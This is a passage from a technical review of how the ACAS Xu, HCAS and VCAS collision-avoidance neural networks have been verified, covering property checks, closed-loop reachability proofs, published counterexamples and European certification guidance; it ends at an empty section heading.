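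The network violates property 7, but the table satisfies it in the same case. The network orders a strong turn somewhere with 100 seconds left, which the table does not do at any grid point. The network also violates property 8, which the table satisfies. Both results point to faults in the networks, but the evidence for property 7 is weaker because the tables are a different version and the violation may lie between grid points. For property 8, the developers had already found that the network disagreed with their own table.

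Properties 1 (COC's score is at most 1,500) and 2 (COC does not have the worst score) are harder to interpret because the diagrams contain no scores. The reported results for both are identical for all five previous advisories, which suggests that Boniol and colleagues tested the same substitute for both. They most likely tested whether the table returns COC whenever the intruder is distant and slow.

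If so, the reported violations of property 2 may not be real. A table that continues a strong turn when COC has the second-best score would fail the substitute but satisfy the original. The positive results for property 2 after a weak turn would still be valid, since an advisory with the best score cannot also have the worst. For property 1, neither passing nor failing the substitute would show whether the original holds, because the best score can be above 1,500 and a score below 1,500 need not be the best. Boniol and colleagues say they confirmed every counterexample in the original tables, which do contain scores, but they do not say whether they compared the scores or only the advisories.

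The positive results also have limits. If a precondition contains no grid point, the table satisfies the property automatically. Boniol and colleagues do not say how many grid points each precondition contains. A measured state inside a precondition can also round to a grid point outside it, as in Jia and Rinard's check of property 9.

Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, which requires COC when an intruder no faster than the ownship is directly behind it, at least 8,500 ft away and on nearly the same heading. The tables satisfy it for all five previous advisories. The speed condition relates two inputs, so no single box can describe it. None of the original ten properties uses a condition of this kind. Decision diagrams handle such conditions easily, and solvers like Reluplex can also handle this one because it is linear.

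### Whether a network is still needed

Running the networks on every grid point produces a complete list of advisories, which the aircraft could carry instead of the networks. For HCAS, this would save memory. At one byte per state, a plain list for all 40 networks takes up 2.05 MiB, while the networks take up 3.22 MiB before any corrections and needed about 77 hours of training. For VCAS, the plain list takes up 34.8 MiB, which is less than a sixth of the size of the finished safety net but more than the 20 MiB that Christensen and colleagues expect from a compact format.

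Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with the 4 GiB that the table-based ACAS X needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and just over one for VCAS. But the ACAS X table covers far more states, and it stores scores, which their networks do not reproduce. With every score stored in four bytes, the HCAS table would take up about 41 MiB and the VCAS table about 1,250 MiB. The safety nets would then be about nine times smaller than the table for HCAS and about six times smaller for VCAS.

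The same objection is stronger for the full table, because the decision diagrams are exact and faster than the networks. At 11.9 MB, they also fit easily within the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues set as a target for older avionics. If the only task is to return the table's advisory for one intruder in a known state, it is hard to see what a network adds.

A network can give sensible answers between grid points, which is one argument for using one. Julian and colleagues suggested that this is why their networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions in simulation than the table. Rounding the inputs to the table's grid removes that advantage. Jia and Rinard point out that the grid can be finer than the table's. Halving the spacing along all five inputs multiplies the number of points by about 32, and running the large network on all of them would take about half a minute. A plain list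 would grow 32-fold, while the network would stay the same size. But the table has no entries at the new points, so the network's outputs there would have to be checked against properties that someone has written down.

The better argument for the networks is that ACAS Xu needs the scores when there are several intruders or noisy measurements, because it then combines the scores of several states before choosing an advisory. The diagrams do not store the scores, so they cannot support this. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing them would take about 15 additional bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. The published networks hold approximate versions of all five scores in 2.4 MB.

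Enumeration could also provide a guarantee for the combined scores. Suppose it shows that every network score is within ε of the table's score at every grid point. If the weights of the sample states are positive and add up to one, each weighted total is also within ε of the table's total. The network then chooses the same advisory as the table whenever the table's best total exceeds every other total by more than 2ε. This calculation requires the largest error on the grid, but Jia and Rinard report only average errors, and Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks without the scores.

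## Whether correct advisories keep the aircraft apart

Solver proofs, box comparisons and enumeration all concern one decision at a time. An encounter involves dozens of decisions, and advisories that each look sensible can still lead to a collision. Property 3, for example, forbids only COC when an intruder is close ahead and approaching, so a network that alternated between strong left and strong right would satisfy it while the aircraft flew almost straight on. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties sanity checks. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main challenges.

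Closed-loop analysis covers the whole cycle, which repeats once a second. A network issues an advisory, the ownship turns at the advised rate while the intruder flies on, and the new positions and headings determine the next inputs. Each advisory therefore affects the next one twice, by moving the aircraft and by helping to select which of the 45 networks runs next. Most studies model each aircraft as a point with constant speed v, heading φ and turn rate u:

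x′ = v cos φ, y′ = v sin φ, φ′ = u

The ownship's turn rate u is 0, ±1.5 or ±3 degrees per second. The goal is to prove that the two aircraft never come closer than 500 ft while they lack vertical separation.

### Following the encounter forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer cut the state space of HCAS and VCAS into cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory that a network can give in each cell. Their method assumes that any of these advisories could come from any point in the cell. For each advisory, the equations of motion give bounds on where the aircraft can be a second later, and every cell that overlaps those bounds counts as reachable. The calculation starts from all cells in which an encounter can begin. It fails if it reaches a cell that contains a near mid-air collision, and it succeeds if the set of reachable cells stops changing without including such a cell. In that case the aircraft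 stay safe indefinitely, because another second would only produce the same cells.

The computed reachable set is always somewhat larger than the true one. A proof of safety is therefore sound, but a collision found in the computed set may result only from the approximation.

For VCAS, the intruder flies level, and 653,600 cells cover altitude differences of up to 3,000 ft, while the table goes up to 8,000 ft. ReluVal needed 5.5 CPU-hours. If the pilot follows each advisory at the average acceleration assumed in the table, the aircraft are at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation, more than the required 100 ft. The proof still holds if the acceleration differs from that average by up to 5 ft/s², but it fails at 6 ft/s².

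For HCAS, the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s on a straight path. The analysis covers every position and heading within the 50,000 ft range, using 74.1 million cells and 227 CPU-hours for the networks alone. It checks the distance once a second and proves that the aircraft are at least 1,046 ft apart at every check. At these speeds, the distance can fall at most about 190 ft lower between checks, so the aircraft stay safely apart then too.

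Julian and Kochenderfer also calculated how long the system could ignore an intruder, for example while dealing with another one. Safety still holds if the system starts to react when the intruder enters a circle that extends 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it.

The HCAS proof tolerates little error in its assumptions. Slightly less exact turns made a collision reachable. After Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks, the proof held with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but the networks alerted more often. With position errors of up to 5 percent, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right, so the calculation could not rule out endless reversals. The proof also failed when the two aircraft had equal speeds.

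Delay caused a similar problem in VCAS. If the pilot reacts up to three seconds late, the ownship may climb past the intruder while still following an old advisory to climb, and the network then reverses its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule that blocks a second reversal, so the proof applies to the networks combined with that rule.

### Partial proofs for the published networks

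Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied forward reachability to the published ACAS Xu networks. They assumed equal altitude, which leaves five of the 45 networks in use, and set the ownship's speed to 700 ft/s and the intruder's to 600 ft/s. In their model, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are exact, and each advisory takes effect one second after the measurement. An encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 ft. Their analysis also covers every instant between decisions, which the HCAS analysis does not.

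The analysis divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells. If it could not prove a cell safe, it split the cell into eight and repeated the check, up to twice. After about 12 days on a 24-core server, it had proved safety for 90.3 percent of the starting states. The share was only about 75 percent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

The other 9.7 percent are undecided, and some of these cases may not be due to the networks. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft meet after about six seconds. Even a strong turn at the first opportunity would leave them only about 485 ft apart at the closest point, just under the 500 ft limit, so no network could have reached 100 percent under these assumptions.

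*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) compares two tools on ten encounters at equal altitude. Each encounter fixes both aircraft's speeds and headings and varies only the ownship's starting position. The intruder flies straight, and the system makes a decision every two seconds instead of every second. Both tools found all ten encounters safe. The study appeared in a journal in 2023 as *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*.

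The tool NNV handled squares 200 ft on a side. When the intruder approached from directly behind, it ran out of memory unless the position varied along only one axis. The other tool, nnenum, handled rectangles of 10,000 by 400 ft, an area a hundred times larger. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no running times. For nnenum, they approximate the aircraft's motion with linear equations. They check this approximation against simulations but do not bound its error, so the nnenum results are weaker than the proofs by Clavière and colleagues. Even the larger rectangles cover almost none of the possible encounters.

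In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combined nnenum with Verse, a program that computes how a system's state can evolve. They analysed two encounters, each with starting positions along a 2,000 ft line. The first was safe. In the second, where the ownship flew at 690 ft/s and the intruder at 1,147 ft/s, about half of the computed flight paths crossed the intruder's. Verse learns some of its bounds from simulations, and those bounds are guaranteed only with high probability.

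### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran searched in the opposite direction and covered the full range of speeds, with and without a difference in altitude. Their assumptions favour the system: the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory at once. The search works as follows:

1. Divide all near mid-air collision states into small sets by position, heading, speeds and last advisory. With the coarsest settings there are 1,267,200 sets.
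2. Move each set back by one second. The last advisory fixes the turn rate, so the program can calculate the earlier states exactly.
3. Round these states to a grid and run the networks that could have been active. Keep the states in which a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart. In the second case, an encounter that begins out of range ends in a collision.

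The rounding resembles Jia and Rinard's but applies to positions, headings and speeds, not to the network's inputs. Because rounding changes the system, Bak and Tran replay every counterexample without it. If the collision disappears, they use a finer grid. They prove that this process eventually either shows the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks, which also failed. In one counterexample, the aircraft are at the same altitude, and the ownship is flying at 114 ft/s while the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s.

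| Time | Distance | Direction to the intruder | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | 165° to the left | COC |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | 166° to the left | Weak right |
| 16 s | 45,667 ft | Directly behind | Weak right |
| 36 s | 25,891 ft | 149° to the right | Weak right |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | 120° to the right | Strong right |
| 58 s | 3,418 ft | 107° to the right | Weak right |
| 60 s | 1,299 ft | 101° to the right | Strong right |
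| 61 s | 254 ft | 77° to the right | Near mid-air collision |

If both aircraft had flown straight, the intruder would have crossed behind the ownship and passed about 4,300 ft away. Instead, the networks turn the ownship right by almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path. Every advisory from the eighth second on is a right turn, so the fault does not come from switching between left and right. A requirement that the network not return COC when a fast intruder approaches would not have caught the fault either.

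In another counterexample, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. However, nearly a minute remained before the collision, and a sustained turn in the other direction would also have avoided it.

A third case lasts 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. Shortly before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its angle jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

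A fourth case starts with the aircraft 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. Its details are less certain, because Bak and Tran list 50 seconds among the nine values of τ where other descriptions of the networks list 40. If 40 is correct, their simulation ran the wrong network for about ten seconds of this encounter. The discrepancy does not affect the cases at equal altitude, which use only the networks for τ = 0.

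Such collisions are rare among random encounters. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations at equal altitude, with starting states spread evenly over the full ranges, and found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs. The fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system has no collisions if the ownship flies at 1,000 ft/s or more, the top 18 percent of its speed range. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies only to the rounded system and checks the distance between the aircraft once a second. At closing speeds of up to 2,400 ft/s, two aircraft can pass through each other's 500 ft circle between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

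### Why HCAS passed and the prototype failed

Julian and Kochenderfer's proof and Bak and Tran's counterexamples are both valid, because they concern different systems under different conditions.

| | HCAS proof | ACAS Xu counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 5 hidden layers of 25 units | 45, each with 6 hidden layers of 50 units |
| Position of the intruder | x and y coordinates | Distance and angle |
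| Maximum distance | 50,000 ft | 60,760 ft |
| Ownship's speed | 200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 185 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Speed appears to matter most. The ACAS Xu networks fail at other speeds, but when Bak and Tran ran their search with the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, it proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. At those speeds the ownship can outrun the intruder, whereas most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations involve a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. The x and y coordinates may also help HCAS, since they have no jump directly behind the ownship.

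The counterexamples rule out a proof that the published networks keep the aircraft apart over their full speed range, so any later proof has to change the networks or narrow the conditions. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes closed-loop properties with several sets of assumptions as a benchmark for other researchers. Its results come from randomly generated test cases.

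### Proofs with no time limit

A property of single outputs can guarantee separation if it is derived from an analysis of the aircraft's motion. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive such properties using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion.

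Their proof starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and an *invariant*, a condition that excludes collisions and that every permitted action preserves. If the invariant holds at the start and the controller takes only permitted actions, it holds forever. A solver then has to check one statement about the network, for every state s:

if s satisfies the invariant, the network's advisory in s is permitted

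This has the same form as the ten properties, but the proof about the envelope turns it into a guarantee for the whole flight, so the solver does not have to track the aircraft over time.

In 2015, Jeannin and co-authors proved a suitable envelope for vertical collision avoidance. According to Teuber and colleagues, that work also showed that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. The 2025 review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* lists a later formal proof about ACAS X that treats the encounter as a game.

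The envelope contains polynomial conditions, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues replace the curves with straight pieces, run the verifier nnenum on the resulting regions and check each possible counterexample against the exact conditions.

The analysis covers eight VCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except COC, with an intruder in level flight. It includes altitude differences of up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It excludes any decision to return COC. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and checking each took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one example, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb and advises a descent, and a near mid-air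 collision follows six seconds later.

Two safe networks do not make the whole system safe, because their advisories can cause the system to switch to one of the other six. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for those two when the intruder climbs or descends.

These failures do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VCAS. The networks in the 2024 study are larger, with six hidden layers of 45 units. The earlier proof also considers only states the system can reach from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues require a permitted advisory in every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the system might never reach by following its own advice.

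In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the same logic to a car on a highway. They proved that their control model avoids collisions within a single lane on trips of any length, but they also found many counterexamples that point to faults in the simulator supplied for the task. No comparable proof appears to have been published for ACAS Xu's turning networks.

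## How the verified domain compares with the envelope in aviation standards

The closed-loop results depend heavily on how fast the two aircraft fly, and each study chose its own speeds. DO-386 and ED-275, the US and European standards for ACAS Xu, give the speeds and distances that a standard system must handle. Christensen and colleagues compared these limits with those of HCAS. The table below adds the published ACAS Xu networks to their comparison.

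| | HCAS | Published ACAS Xu networks | DO-386 and ED-275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Up to 56,000 ft | Up to 60,760 ft | Up to 14 nautical miles (about 85,000 ft) head-on |
| Both angles | All | All | All |
| Ownship's speed | 200 ft/s only | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 600 knots (1,013 ft/s) |
| Intruder's speed | 200 ft/s only | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 600 knots |
| Highest closing speed | 400 ft/s | 2,400 ft/s | 1,200 knots (2,025 ft/s) |
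| τ | 8 values up to 60 s | 9 values up to 100 s | Continuous |
| Previous advisory | One of five | One of five | Turn direction, target track angle, reversals, coordination |
| Output | Five turn advisories | Five turn advisories | Turns towards a target track angle, combined with climbs and descents |
| Grid states per network | 53,792 | None (continuous inputs) | About 1.2 billion (estimate) |

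Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close a gap of 14 nautical miles in 42 seconds. They close the 56,000 ft range of HCAS in 28 seconds, so a system with that range would have a third less time to react.

The published networks come closer to the standard than HCAS does, but their input box and the envelope only partly overlap. The box leaves out the outer four nautical miles, which make up about half the area around the ownship, and any ownship slower than 100 ft/s. It also includes speeds the standard does not require. In about 30 percent of its speed combinations, at least one aircraft flies faster than 600 knots.

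Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an ownship at 1,000 ft/s or more, but the standard stops at 1,013 ft/s (600 knots), so nearly all of that proof concerns speeds outside the envelope. Their counterexample with an ownship at 114 ft/s is also outside it, because the intruder flies at 652 knots. The speed limit does not rule out their 159-second case, in which the intruder flies at 231 knots.

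Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the full envelope, with spacing comparable to that of the open-source tables, would have 1.2 billion states for one combination of τ and previous advisory. This is about 22,000 times the size of one HCAS grid. The tables that Boniol and colleagues describe as certified are much coarser, with 12 values for each speed and about 9 million states per combination.

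Enumeration would be feasible on either grid. On the finer one, checking 40 networks at 1.2 billion states each would take about 13 hours on one processor core, at a microsecond per state. Memory is the bigger problem. If the networks were wrong at 0.35 percent of the states, as they are for HCAS, the safety net would need 168 million corrections. At 21 bytes each (five coordinates and an advisory), they would take up 3.5 GB, about as much as the table the networks replace. The same error rate on the coarser grid would require only about 33 MB. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their HCAS and VCAS sizes as estimates for a certified system.

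### What "entire" refers to in each study

Christensen and colleagues write that Damour and colleagues' system agrees with the table "across the entire operational domain", although they note in the same paragraph that the check fixed τ and both speeds. They accurately claim that their own system gives correct outputs over the "entire discretized input space", but that space consists of grid points at a single speed.

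| Study | What the check covers completely | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Every point in the preconditions of the proved properties | All but one part in 5,200 of the 45 input boxes |
| Damour and colleagues | All distances and angles in the table's range, including points between grid points | Every τ except 0; every speed except 438 ft/s (ownship) and 414 ft/s (intruder) |
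| Jia and Rinard | 860,672 grid points with speeds of 50 to 200 ft/s | Faster aircraft; the network without rounding |
| Christensen and colleagues | All 2.15 million HCAS grid points | Every speed except 200 ft/s; the networks without rounding |
| Boniol and colleagues | All 450 million states of five full tables | The scores; any neural network |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HCAS encounters within 50,000 ft | Every speed except 200 ft/s (ownship) and 185 ft/s (intruder); turning intruders |
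| Bak and Tran | The rounded ACAS Xu system with an ownship at 1,000 ft/s or more | Slower ownships; the system without rounding |

Only Boniol and colleagues worked through a complete table that they describe as certified, and they checked decision diagrams instead of networks.

### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out the evidence it expects in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Much of that evidence has to cover the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system or component has to function. Christensen and colleagues list eleven objectives from the paper that a complete check of the grid helps to meet. Five of them concern the trained network's behaviour over the ODD:

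| Objective | What the applicant has to provide | Christensen and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Quantifiable generalization bounds | The corrected system makes no error at any grid point |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained network against its requirements | The check tests every grid point against the table |
| LM-12 | Evidence of stability over the whole ODD | The check includes every edge case and corner case on the grid |
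| LM-13 | Evidence of robustness in adverse conditions | The grid covers the ODD, and a range check detects inputs outside it |
| LM-14 | Verification of the generalization bounds on test data | The whole grid serves as test data |

Four further objectives, IMP-09 to IMP-12, ask for similar evidence about the version of the network that runs on the aircraft.

The answer to LM-10 is convincing. If the system is required to return the table's advisory at every grid point, the check tests every case, which a test set drawn from a continuous input space cannot do. But the requirement covers only the best advisory, not the scores.

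The answer to LM-12 is weaker. It concerns stability, meaning that a minor change in the input does not change the output. The check establishes the advisory at each grid point, but neighbouring points may have different advisories. Because inputs are rounded to the nearest grid point, even a tiny movement across the midpoint between two such points switches the advisory abruptly. An engineer could use the stored outputs to count these jumps and judge whether they are acceptable, but Christensen and colleagues instead treat stability as a by-product of the check.

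They also use the same data for training, validation and testing. EASA normally expects validation on independent data, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The departure seems reasonable, because independent data show how a network performs on cases it has not seen, and on a finite grid there are no such cases.

How much a check covers also depends on who defines the ODD. EASA commissioned the research project MLEAP, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, to find concrete means of compliance for its objectives. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), defines the ODD for ACAS Xu by the network's input parameters, according to Christensen and colleagues. Under this definition, a check of every input covers the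 whole ODD.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) develops a more detailed ODD for the same kind of system. Other ODDs include the weather and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues regard the two approaches as equivalent for their purposes. That is fair for a comparison with the table, because a slow pilot does not change what the table contains, but it would not be fair for a claim about safety. Julian and Kochenderfer's VCAS proof failed when the pilot could react up to three seconds late.

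A draft aviation standard uses two operational design domains (ODDs), one for the system and one for the component that contains the network. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) describe this distinction in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* and call ACAS Xu a very specific problem with a domain of just five numbers. The input box can serve as the component's ODD, but the developer must also show that this ODD follows from the system's.

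### Proposed Issue 3 and the route to approval

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August, and its *More information on the concept paper consultation* still lists the paper as a proposal.

The new issue keeps LM-10 almost word for word as SU-LM-11, but splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, which requires a generalization bound in advance, and SU-LM-14, which requires verification afterwards. Christensen and colleagues see the split as an advantage because a complete check satisfies SU-LM-14, but they concede that statistical bounds remain too loose to satisfy S-LM-06 for large networks. The complete check does not itself meet S-LM-06, unless EASA accepts that it makes an advance bound unnecessary.

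The concept papers are guidance. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the first formal proposal for AI trustworthiness specifications in European aviation, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

Bezzecchi and co-authors also report that, however complete the coverage, EASA will at first reject machine learning in items at assurance levels A and B, the two strictest. A collision-avoidance network would probably fall into one of these levels, since a wrong advisory can cause a collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with less critical functions. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. Like the ACAS Xu networks, this network replaces something that needs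 more computing resources, in this case a slow algorithm, but it is at level D and only advises the pilot.

### Whether the generalization gap is zero

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average error in use and its average error on the data used to build it:

gap = E[err(x)] − (1/n) Σ err(xᵢ)

The expectation E is taken over the encounters that aircraft actually meet, and the sum is taken over the n training points. Christensen and colleagues claim that their safety nets reduce this gap to exactly zero.

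Let T be the table, g the network with its stored corrections, and q the rounding to the grid. The check shows that g matches T at every grid point, and q(x) is always a grid point, so

g(q(x)) = T(q(x))

for every input x within the range. If T(q(x)) is the correct advisory for x, both averages are zero, and the gap is zero for any distribution of encounters.

The networks' zero error after the corrections matters more than the zero gap between training and test error. Before the corrections, the HCAS networks disagree with the table at 0.35 percent of the grid points, yet the measured gap is already zero because the training points are also the test points. The gap might not stay zero in flight, where encounters may cluster around the states that the networks get wrong. With the corrections, the error no longer depends on how the encounters are distributed.

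The claim fails if the correct advisory is not T(q(x)). If the original tables interpolate, as Christensen and colleagues say, the error is the share of encounters in which interpolation and rounding give different advisories. They did not measure this share, but they call the rounding a deliberate deviation.

Even with a zero gap, the table itself could still be wrong. The 2024 concept paper covers this problem for surrogate models, which approximate more accurate models using less computation. Objective SU-01 requires evidence of the reference model's accuracy, and SU-02 requires the applicant to deal with the extra uncertainty of using a surrogate, which EASA describes as potentially "another step away from reality". EASA has mainly physics simulations in mind, so these objectives may not formally apply to a decision table. But the ACAS Xu table also comes from a simplified model of how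 aircraft move. Christensen and colleagues discuss eleven objectives, which include neither SU-01 nor SU-02. The official table is at least backed by the standard, unlike the HCAS table.

### An assurance case for an unfinished standard

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Gabreau and four co-authors (2022) built one for ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. Christensen and colleagues summarize its core, which runs as follows:

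1. The claim is that the networks and their safety net together meet the learning-assurance objectives of a future aviation standard.
2. The reference table is the formal specification, so the system meets its requirements if its decisions agree with the table's.
3. Performance measurements and formal verification provide the evidence of agreement.
4. Wherever the networks and the table disagree, the safety net supplies the table's decision.

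Step 4 works only if step 3 has found every disagreement. Damour and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the assurance case, searched for disagreements at only one pair of speeds. The argument is a plausible plan for certification, but the published evidence supports it for only a small part of the domain.

Gabreau and co-authors also had to anticipate what the standard would require. They call their paper a free interpretation of a draft by two working groups, SAE G-34 in the US and EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe. The groups are writing a single document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Some sources, such as StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, call it AS6983.

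EUROCAE held an open consultation on the draft in August and September 2025, but the publication date has slipped repeatedly. Belcaid and colleagues expected a public version in the second quarter of 2025. An older version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2025, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026. The current page still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

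### The domain in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal proofs about neural networks in general. The standard defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterized by attributes of the environment. It contrasts local robustness with global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, and gives air traffic collision avoidance as an example of a field that suits global properties. Each input in that field has a meaning, so an engineer can state which values to expect in real use.

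ACAS Xu partly fits this description. It has five physical attributes with a range for each, but these are not the ranges expected in real use under the aviation standard.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 also defines a *bounded domain* as one with a finite number of objects. Read literally, this excludes a box of real numbers, so the ACAS Xu input domain qualifies only if the inputs are on a grid or in a computer's finite number format. A bounded domain can still be far too large to enumerate. The standard's example is the set of 8-bit colour images with n pixels, which has up to 256³ⁿ members, or about 10⁷² for a ten-pixel image.

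The standard's *stability criterion* for a classifier is met when one decision holds for every input in a domain. Applying it requires knowing the expected output in advance. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 of Katz and colleagues have this form, and each property's precondition defines its domain. The criterion cannot hold over the full input box, because different encounters need different advisories. For behaviour over many steps, the standard has a *reachability criterion*, which specifies initial states, a model of the environment and the states to avoid. The closed-loop studies follow this pattern, and the standard again uses aircraft collision avoidance as an example.

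### What no input box contains

The networks process one intruder at a time. On the grid described by Boniol and colleagues, a single intruder can be in about 7.5 million states for a given ownship speed and previous advisory. Two intruders can be in about 28 trillion pairs of states. With 60 combinations of ownship speed and previous advisory, there are 1.7 quadrillion cases. At a microsecond per case, one processor core would need more than 50 years to check them all, and a third intruder would multiply the number of cases by 2.5 million. If the system adds up the scores for k intruders, bounding the error of each score by ε would make this enumeration unnecessary, because every total would be within kε of the table's.

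Sensor errors arise before the network receives its inputs. A diagram of ACAS Xu by the DEEL certification workgroup (2022) places the sensors and the estimation of the aircraft's state before the decision tables. A faulty measurement can therefore produce a valid input that describes the wrong encounter. The system returns the table's advisory for that encounter, and neither a range check nor a comparison with the table reveals the mistake. Christensen and colleagues narrow the problem by assuming European Class C airspace, in which every aircraft broadcasts its position. This assumption excludes intruders that do not broadcast, but aircraft can still transmit incorrect positions.

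Inputs beyond the stated ranges are easier to detect. Christensen and colleagues propose a range check and leave the response to the surrounding system. This works for an intruder 70,000 ft away, but the HCAS networks have no speed input, so they return the same advisory whether the intruder flies at 200 or 900 ft/s. A range check that included speed would reject almost every real encounter, because the only permitted value is 200 ft/s. The aircraft would then need another way to avoid the intruder, with its own evidence of safety.

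## Why partitioning fails for networks that read images

ACAS Xu's boxes leave gaps, but engineers can say what each box contains. A network that reads camera images also has a range for every input, usually 0 to 255 for the brightness of a pixel, yet nobody appears to have covered the operating envelope of such a network with boxes. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, proposes starting the certification of critical functions with networks that have a few scalar inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, and explicitly rules out images. The company's method for proving limits on generalization error, presented in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière), partitions the whole input space and is meant for the same kind of network.

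ACAS Xu meets four conditions that make this possible. Image networks fail the first three, and many fail the fourth.

| Condition | ACAS Xu network | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs | 5 | 784 for a tiny grey image, 150,528 for a standard photo classifier |
| Bounds that enclose only meaningful inputs | Any five values within the limits describe an encounter | Almost any set of pixel values within the limits is noise |
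| A reference answer for every input | The table, through its nearest grid point | Human labels for a finite collection of images |
| A small piecewise-linear network | 300 ReLUs, 13,305 parameters | Often millions of parameters, sometimes with functions that are not piecewise linear |

### Counting boxes

Dividing each of five inputs into 40 intervals gives 40⁵ boxes, or about 102 million. DeepPoly needed 3 milliseconds per box in the comparison by Damour and colleagues. At that rate, a first pass over all the boxes would take about three and a half days.

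MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, contains greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so a network that reads them has 784 inputs. Halving the range of each pixel just once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. A verifier limited to 102 million boxes could halve the ranges of only 26 of the 784 pixels. Checking every possible image individually is even less feasible, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

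The 10²³⁶ boxes would also be far too coarse. One of them contains every image whose pixels all lie in the darker half of the range. Halving the brightness of any picture of a digit puts it in this box, so the box contains all ten digits in every handwriting, and no single answer is right for the whole box. In the ACAS Xu table, by contrast, all the corners have the same advisory in 87 percent of boxes.

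### Splitting ReLUs instead of pixels

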